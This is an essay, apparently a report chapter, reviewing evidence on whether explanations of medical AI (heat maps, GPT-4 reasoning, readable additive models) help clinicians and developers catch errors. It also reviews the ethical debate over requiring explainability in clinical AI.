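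Clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right on their own. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with the heat maps helping by at most about 7 points, which would not have been enough to undo the harm. As in the apartment experiments, most participants did not use the information that could have revealed the error.

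*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation in a trial with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. Some physicians saw the suspicious area marked on the patient's own image, and others saw similar images from other patients. When the software's advice was correct, physicians did better with marked areas (92.8% right) than with similar images (85.3%). When the advice was wrong, marked areas gave physicians no more protection than similar images did, and they were right only 23.6% of the time with marked areas and 26.1% with similar images.

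Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians advice that experts had verified, with or without marks on the image. Physicians who were not experts in the task benefited from the marks. But a trial that uses only correct advice cannot detect misplaced trust, because anything that makes physicians agree with the advice more often will raise their accuracy.

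Better evidence for heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had radiologists check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% for those who saw heat maps and 79.1% for those who saw only the software's output. Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. According to the preprint (Senoner and colleagues, 2024), the groups had 52 and 61 radiologists, and those with heat maps happened to have more experience, averaging 15.4 years compared with 11.9. Their advantage in accuracy remained after the researchers allowed for experience.

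Gains were smaller elsewhere. In one part of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 84.0% with the software's predictions to 86.3% with explanations added. In the breast-lesion study, a heat map alone did not help, but a heat map with a statement of the software's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%. The stated certainty had the most influence on whether radiologists changed a diagnosis. Knowing how certain the software is can help a doctor decide when to rely on it, but doesn't explain how it reached its answer.

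### Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4

Language models can give a doctor an argument instead of a coloured map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several ways of presenting such advice. In late 2025 they recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who each diagnosed 20 patients. The patients were teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

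The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, using a version from early 2024:

- a bare answer, with at most a brief reason that often just rephrased the case
- a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw bare answers. The second difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Neither bare answers nor lists significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

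Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, so the groups received different answers as well as different explanations.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists' accuracy where advice was equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | 77.6% |
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 89.6% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | 95.8% |
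| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 94.0% |

GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 15 when it gave only an answer. The extra correct answer can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it by up to 5 percentage points, which is a large part of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, shown in the last column of the table, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 4.4 points more accurate than those given bare answers, but the difference was not significant. Radiologists given lists were the most accurate.

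Judging by the percentages and group sizes, there were only eight such cases, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. Spitzer and colleagues also object that it leaves out the cases where GPT-4's support made the most difference. It does, but in those cases the result could equally be due to better advice or to a better explanation.

Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead of bare answers when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and its explanation were right (p = 0.016). When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, its lead was no longer significant at the 5% level. The trial is good evidence that this kind of advice can help radiologists with difficult cases, but weaker evidence that the reasoning was what helped them.

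Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its mistakes. They measured how often each group's diagnoses matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, they used the first one.

| Advice | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
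| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were far better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those shown lists, but no better than those shown only an answer. Their clearest advantage over the answer-only group was on cases where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. They accepted the diagnosis in 94.0% of these cases, though checking the reasoning carefully should have made them more hesitant. More likely, a detailed argument made them readier to agree, which helped because GPT-4 was usually right.

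These percentages need some caution, because the wrong diagnoses differed between the groups and some mistakes are more tempting than others. There were four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, five with bare answers and seven at the top of the lists.

The lists' failure is still surprising, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses and a list could have made them more careful. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis listed was wrong, the second was right, but radiologists usually chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. This may be why some radiologists made mistakes when the right diagnosis wasn't listed, but it doesn't explain why they overlooked it when it was.

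GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. If the radiologists shown step-by-step answers had accepted every one, they would have scored 80%, which is higher than they scored using their own judgement. They evidently lost more by rejecting correct diagnoses than they gained by catching errors. The groups rated the advice as about equally helpful.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

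Written explanations did worse in an earlier trial that kept the AI's advice constant. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but all four used the same classifier, and the researchers chose cases on which it was right 70% of the time.

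Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the advice was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They were also more likely to agree with the software in general.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation scored well, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the software if they saw a written explanation than if they saw none. In one case, the software wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation, and participants tended to agree with it.

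Participants nevertheless liked written explanations best. They judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate, on average, than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, participants who saw both written text and heat maps were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the two to judge whether the software was right. To use this result, a developer would have to make explanations reliably worse when the diagnosis is wrong, which is difficult because a language model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong diagnosis.

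Researchers can test whether doctors use an explanation's content by giving them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, using software that recommends insulin doses. A hospital in Shanghai had been using the software since 2022. The software lists the ten facts about the patient that most affected the recommended dose, such as a recent blood glucose reading, and shows whether each raised or lowered it.

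Eight clinicians first worked with genuine explanations on 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 units when they saw the recommended dose and 0.89 units when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

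For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each fact appeared with the effect of a different one. The benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss, most of all for the junior doctors. The content of the explanations therefore influenced the clinicians, not just their presence. But the clinicians did not reliably recognise and disregard the shuffled explanations, although the screen still showed the recommended dose. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

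The genuine explanations were also a problem, because He and colleagues had asked specialists to review them and then added rules that forced them to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and his blood glucose had risen. The original explanation showed this combination as lowering the recommended dose, which the specialists considered wrong, so a new rule made the explanation show it as raising the dose. After several such changes, the share of items that specialists judged entirely correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

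The rules changed the explanations but not the network that recommended the doses. If the explanation method had made a mistake, the rule corrected it, but if the network really was treating rising glucose as a reason to give less insulin, the rule hid a dangerous fault from the doctors. Specialists' agreement with an explanation measures how plausible it is and does not show which of these happened.

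### What the trials measured

Many studies in this area are too small or too loosely designed to separate the effect of an explanation from other influences. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heat maps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. The three radiologists read the same scans first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan twice. They also never saw the software's answer without a map, so the maps may have helped only by revealing that answer.

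Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They call this evidence "methodologically fragile". They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design, and admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In their review, heat maps and similar explanations were more often linked to better opinions of the software than to better decisions. Explanations based on similar cases or on medical concepts improved decisions in several studies. This benefit depends on the comparison, since similar images did worse than marks on the patient's own X-ray in Prinster and colleagues' study.

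Even a careful trial can miss an effect if the task is too easy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with explanations laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout affected how long they took and how much they trusted the system, but not their accuracy. However, they chose from three options and were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable system and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so no layout could have improved their accuracy by much.

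The main trials measured whether clinicians reached the right diagnosis or dose, not whether they understood the model. An explanation can improve these decisions without improving understanding of the model. For example, a heat map may draw a radiologist's attention to a lesion she had missed, and GPT-4's reasoning may remind her of a disease she had forgotten. Kayser and colleagues decided not to test whether clinicians could predict the model's output, because radiological predictions are too nuanced and the explanations too specific to each finding. It is therefore unknown whether the radiologists who did better with explanations could have predicted the software's output for the next patient.

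The trials also provide little evidence about effects on patients. In most, clinicians read vignettes, or short case descriptions, on a screen, and mistakes could not harm anyone. Spitzer and colleagues note that they did not assess the harm that wrong diagnoses could do. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compare their study to an early drug trial and say a larger trial in real clinics would have to follow. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that most measured short-term performance on a task. Of the 26 that dealt with treatment decisions, four evaluated the software by patient outcomes. One of the four, a randomised trial of asthma software, counted patients' flare-ups. To learn how explanations affect patients, researchers would have to run a similar trial in which both groups of doctors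 get the same advice but only one gets the explanation.

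## Medical case reports and the argument for readable models

Developers can also use explanations to look for faults in a model before it reaches any patient. Most of the evidence that this works comes from case reports, each describing how someone discovered that one model, or a handful, relied on the wrong thing. The best-known case is about pneumonia.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

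*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the project also tried a system that learned if-then rules. According to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

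The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the project's purpose was to decide which patients needed a hospital bed. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might have led hospitals to send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

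The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, since they had been trained on the same data. They knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data, but were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, which was less accurate. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

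### An additive model worked by hand

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives age a single weight, so each extra year has to change the score by the same amount. An additive model gives age a curve instead, which can stay flat until 50 and then climb:

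score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(temperature) + f3(asthma) + …

Training finds the shape of each curve. The team's version also had terms for ten pairs of facts, such as age combined with cancer, for 56 terms in all. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the total score into a probability of death.

The short scoring rule below works the same way. Its baseline corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and its values for age and temperature follow the curves that Caruana and colleagues describe. The value for asthma has the right sign, but its size is made up for this example.

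| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline for everyone | −2.2 |
| Younger than 50 | −0.27 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |

A 45-year-old woman with asthma and a temperature of 41.6 °C scores −1.97, which corresponds to a risk of about 12%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is at least 15%, it sends her home. Without the asthma line, she scores −1.47, or about 19%, and the hospital admits her. A doctor with a calculator can check this in a minute and see that the asthma line changed the decision, so the rule is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

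Caruana and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the real model. One is to delete the asthma term, which doesn't disrupt the rest of the model because each curve averages zero across the training patients. But this treats asthma as irrelevant, and they say asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. The other is to have an expert redraw the term so that asthma raises the score. Changing −0.5 to +0.5 in the short rule gives the woman a risk of about 27%. The expert can't use the data to check whether +0.5 is right, because the data come from patients who mostly got the aggressive treatment.

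### What medical knowledge added

Seeing the asthma term was necessary but not enough. Recognising it as a problem also required knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and explaining it required knowing where hospitals send asthmatics. The 46 facts do not include whether a patient went to intensive care, so a person who studied only the model could not have found the reason.

The additive model contained two more terms of this kind, which the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before editing the terms. The curve for heart rate was odd too, because nobody in the dataset had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered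 a zero.

Whether a term is a fault also depends on what people use the model for. In the 2022 talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they usually get, and the model predicts this correctly.

A misleading term is harder to catch when it agrees with what doctors expect. The model predicts a lower risk for patients who have no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a routine blood test, probably because doctors skip the test for patients who seem well. This wouldn't alarm doctors, but if a hospital cut back on testing to save money, the model would start to predict a lower risk for some of its sick patients.

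### Networks that recognised the hospital

Pixels in an X-ray don't have names like "asthma", so when a network relies on the wrong signal, a doctor can't spot it by reading a table. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found such a signal by testing networks on outside data. They trained one network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

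| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixture than on either of its parts. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia. A rule that ignored the picture and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture.

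Zech and colleagues then trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, although most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital. To test whether the pneumonia network used such cues, the team built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

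A network could tell without error whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The team found one cue only by looking at the X-rays. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had reversed colours, with air showing as white.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many AI developers took X-rays of patients with the disease from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and tested them on X-rays from Spain, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The team then looked for the cause. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional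 Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

Saliency maps suggested some causes. They often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that label a patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a different kind of network to redraw X-rays of patients without COVID-19 to look like those of patients with it. It made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but it frequently changed the side labels as well. When they swapped the side labels between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a millionfold, more than after almost any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

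Testing on outside data would have missed some shortcuts. A network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If men make up more of the COVID-19 patients everywhere, a network that relies on sex will do fairly well on outside data without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to do both kinds of check.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Those investigators had some idea of where to look, because side labels and scanners were already known to cause problems. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried to find out what classifiers rely on without listing candidates beforehand. They audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. For each classifier, they trained generators to redraw a picture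 of a skin lesion in two versions, one that the classifier would rate as malignant and one as benign. Two dermatologists, who did not know which was which, examined thousands of these pairs and described the differences in their own words.

The most common difference was that one lesion was darker. Dermatologists regard a dark lesion as a warning sign, and the classifiers generally treated it as one, but a classifier that had never trained on magnified images tended to rate darker lesions in those images as benign. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness, which dermatologists do not commonly use for this diagnosis.

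The team checked the effect of pinkness by changing the colour of 20,260 images. As the pairs had suggested, one classifier rated pinker images as more benign, and another rated them as more malignant. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter a rating. The team could not check most other differences this way, because no available tool reliably changes one without changing others.

The audit listed influences on the classifiers in words that a dermatologist can use. It doesn't explain how a classifier combines them, so a doctor could not use the list to predict the rating for her next patient. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues also warn that reviewers may miss patterns for which people have no concept. They could not separate skin tone from lighting, because their generators may change both together. They also needed the models' weights, which the developers of some other classifiers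 declined to give them.

### Rudin's argument

These investigations took experts a great deal of work, and each uncovered only some of what the networks were doing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the problem by building inherently interpretable models, such as the scoring rule above, whenever a decision is important enough. Her main argument concerns explanations that consist of a second, simpler model:

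1. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some inputs.
3. The person reading it cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

The first two steps amount to Rao's theorem about simpler descriptions. Fleisher replied that people can learn from a simplified model even though it is false. That is a fair answer for a scientist studying how a network generally behaves, but the third step makes it a weaker one for a doctor who needs to know why the network flagged a particular patient.

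Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model works. Her example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and anyone who could read the model could check.

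Rudin also points out that a model with more inputs leaves more room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. If clerks enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The scoring rule above needs only three facts, so the figure would be about 3%.

Her main argument does not cover every way of explaining a network. Swapping the labels on two X-rays produced a fact about the network that is exactly true of those two X-rays, rather than a simpler model that might disagree with the network. But researchers have to guess what to swap, and a doctor has no time to run such experiments on each patient.

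### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's recommendation would have a serious drawback if readable models made many more mistakes. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data, meaning tables of named facts like the pneumonia records. She had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and a co-author wrote that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require one.

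Caruana and colleagues compared several kinds of model on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. One of the models, LogitBoost, is hard to read, like a random forest.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single facts only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
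| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models lost essentially no accuracy, but the comparison leaves out neural networks. On this pneumonia dataset, the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. On the project's other dataset, the networks had scored 0.86 to logistic regression's 0.77, but Caruana and colleagues do not report an additive model for it.

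Making a readable model simpler can also reduce its accuracy. When the team replaced the curves with ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 64 to 68, the AUC fell by about 0.01. A four-line rule would probably lose more. But people who can read a model can use it to correct the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Finding and fixing errors in the data improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

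For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. In one approach, the concept bottleneck model, a network detects features that doctors have names for, such as an asymmetrical lesion, and a simple formula combines them. A doctor can understand the formula, but not how the network detects asymmetry. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, had not seen anyone use such models in clinical practice. A simple final formula also doesn't protect against bad training data. In the COVID-19 study, the performance of a logistic regression that used features from a network dropped as much on outside X-rays as that of the full networks. For text, the language models that OpenAI's team trained to be readable are small. Rudin's claim is therefore well supported for many tables of medical facts, but not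 for images or text.

In the experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a simple model's weights were worse at noticing its errors. Yet both sides of the dispute over accuracy also assume that people benefit from a model they can read.

### Four thousand terms

An additive model can also be too large for people to read in full. The one for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot carefully examine so many, but they think experts can still understand an individual prediction by looking at the terms that contribute most to it. They list the top six for a patient whose predicted risk was 93%. Four were for counts of earlier hospital stays, and two were for large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

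This is a sensible account of a very sick patient, but it covers only a small part of the calculation. Starting from the average risk of 8.9%, her score rose by about 4.95 points to reach 93%. The six terms add up to 1.49 points, which alone would give her a risk of about 30%, so most of the increase came from terms not on the list. A reader could look up every one of those terms, which nobody can do with the units of a neural network. But a doctor who reads only the top six gets a partial explanation, much like one who reads the top ten items from SHAP.

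### How common such failures are

DeGrave collects further cases. Researchers compared groups of patients and found that networks meant to detect a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing it. Another team ran a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe on lesions before and after marking the skin with purple surgical ink, and found that the classifier responded to the ink.

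Reports like these show that a kind of failure can happen and how other developers can look for it, but they can't show how often it happens, because researchers have little reason to write up a model that passed every check. DeGrave says the extent of the problem is unknown. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcuts a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically usable imaging models for COVID-19.

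The rate probably depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast. The search found them in the one collection that computer scientists compiled, but not in the three that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

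The published cases also cannot show whether readable models have fewer faults than opaque ones. The logistic regression and the additive model had both learned that asthma was protective. People found this pattern because they could read it and because it contradicted what doctors knew. A fault that matched doctors' expectations could have stayed in either model.

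## Whether clinical AI should have to be explainable

The researchers who found the asthma error could read their model. Many ethicists think hospitals should use only AI that someone can explain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers that argued for or against such a requirement. The papers reached no consensus and did not move towards one over the six years they span.

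Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make one of the fuller cases for requiring clinical AI to be explainable. They compare AI with laboratory tests. Laboratory staff know in general which chemical reactions produce their results, but they can't explain why one patient's result came out as it did. Amann and colleagues call this kind of general account first-level explainability and an account of a single output second-level explainability. They think the first level may be enough for some uses, but riskier ones will usually need the second. Their reasons for wanting explanations differ a good deal in who must understand the model and how well.

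### Catching mistakes

Developers need to know whether a model responds to the disease or to something like the make of the scanner, and doctors need to know when it is wrong about the patient in front of them. Amann and colleagues think explanations help with both. But they expect doctors to catch mainly systematic errors, which arise when patients differ from those in the training data, rather than random errors, which are much harder to spot.

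There is better evidence that explanations help developers. Developers can study a model's behaviour over thousands of cases, change the inputs and rerun it. Investigators used these methods to find the hospital labels and side markers that some X-ray networks relied on. A doctor has only a few minutes and a single output to look at. In the trials, clinicians often followed wrong advice even when a heat map marked a region that had nothing to do with the disease. This is a good reason to require developers to investigate a model before they sell it, but a weaker reason to require the software to provide explanations to every doctor.

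### Consent

Amann and colleagues say a patient must be told the core principles and risks of an MRI scan before she agrees to it, though she doesn't need every detail of how the scanner works. For AI, they want her doctor to be able to say at least what the model takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain all of that even if nobody understood how the model computes its outputs.

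Opponents of requiring explainability, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, reply that consent has only ever required knowledge of risks and benefits. A drug's package insert, for example, lists side effects without teaching pharmacology. On this view, the patient needs to know what her other options are and how often the model is wrong about people like her. The developer gets that error rate by testing the model, without looking inside it.

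Amann and colleagues have a better argument, which is about values. A model trained to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient would refuse because she cares more about avoiding suffering. She needs to know what the model was trained to maximise, and the developer could tell her in a sentence. Amann and colleagues also want her to know which variables most affect the model's recommendations, so that she and her doctor can judge whether it weighs them as she would. To tell her that, someone has to find out how the model works.

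### Responsibility and disagreement

Doctors have to answer for the decisions they make with AI. Amann and colleagues repeat a warning from Grote and Berens that opaque software may push doctors into "defensive medicine", in which they follow the machine to avoid blame. A paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a possible court case in which a doctor who accepted an unexplained output can say only that it seemed reasonable, and the patient's lawyer can reply that the injury proves the output was unreasonable.

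Blackman and Veerapen reply that a court should judge how the doctor made her decision, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. They compare a black box with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors still weigh them along with everything else they know. The comparison is only partly fair. A doctor can read a guideline's rule, see whom it covers, and notice that her patient has a condition its writers left out, but she can't check a bare risk score this way.

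When a black-box model contradicts a doctor, records of past performance can help her decide which judgment to trust, so some writers go too far when they say she has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Suppose half of 100 skin lesions are malignant, a model correctly classifies 90% of each kind, a doctor correctly classifies 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 lesions on average, and the model will be right about 18 of them. If the doctor knows nothing else that bears on the case, she should side with the model.

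The doctor usually knows something else about the patient. He may have a tattoo or a rare skin disease, so the 90% figure may not apply to him. A faithful explanation could show her whether the tattoo influenced the output. She therefore needs a reason specific to this patient, which is second-level explainability. She needs it most when the patient is unusual.

### Appeals

Patients may also want to challenge a decision, especially when a hospital uses a model to allocate something scarce, such as intensive-care beds. Some writers quoted by Blackman and Veerapen think fairness requires the hospital to publish its reasons and let people dispute them. Others reply that hearing an appeal has never required hospitals to explain how their tools work.

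A patient who appeals needs to know what counted against her and what would have changed the result. An unfaithful explanation is especially harmful here because it can lead her to spend the appeal disproving something that made no difference. For example, the hospital might tell her that missed appointments lowered her priority when the model actually used her age.

Blackman and Veerapen think the problem mostly disappears if a person makes the final decision, because the patient can question that person. This works if the person weighed the case independently, but someone who simply approved the model's ranking has no reasons of their own to give the patient.

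Unfairness to a whole group is easier to find by looking at many patients than by explaining one decision. Amann and colleagues mention a system that Obermeyer and colleagues found to discriminate against people of colour. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. The investigators needed the system's scores, the patients' health records and the developers' choice of target, but not an account of how the model computed the scores.

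### Trust

Doctors may ignore an accurate model if they don't understand it, so a less accurate model that they do understand could do patients more good. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) base much of their case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* on this point. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. Experts are especially prone to it, as are people who find the algorithm opaque.

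Suppose the doctor in the skin-lesion example is right 80% of the time by herself, and the disagreements in which she defers to a model are effectively random. If she defers to the 90%-accurate model in 30% of disagreements, her accuracy rises to 83%. If a readable model is right 87% of the time and she defers to it in 80% of disagreements, her accuracy rises to 85.6%. These rates are invented, and the argument depends on them. If doctors deferred to both models equally often, the more accurate model would improve their accuracy more.

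It is also unclear how much explanations affect which AI tools doctors accept. A review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, reports that explanations can raise trust, lower it or have no effect. The argument from trust also requires only that doctors feel they understand, and a false explanation can produce that feeling as well as a true one. For this reason, *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports, experts agreed to promote only warranted trust, meaning trust with good grounds. If trust needs good grounds, the case for explainability rests on the arguments about errors and responsibility, and the argument from trust adds little except a prediction about what doctors will accept.

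### Aspirin, lithium and accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known argument against requiring clinical AI to be explainable in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report it, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London infers that medicine relies on evidence that treatments work, and that patients should want the same kind of evidence for AI. If a readable model misses more cancers than an opaque one, people may die because someone chose the model they could understand. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that patients gain something in return.

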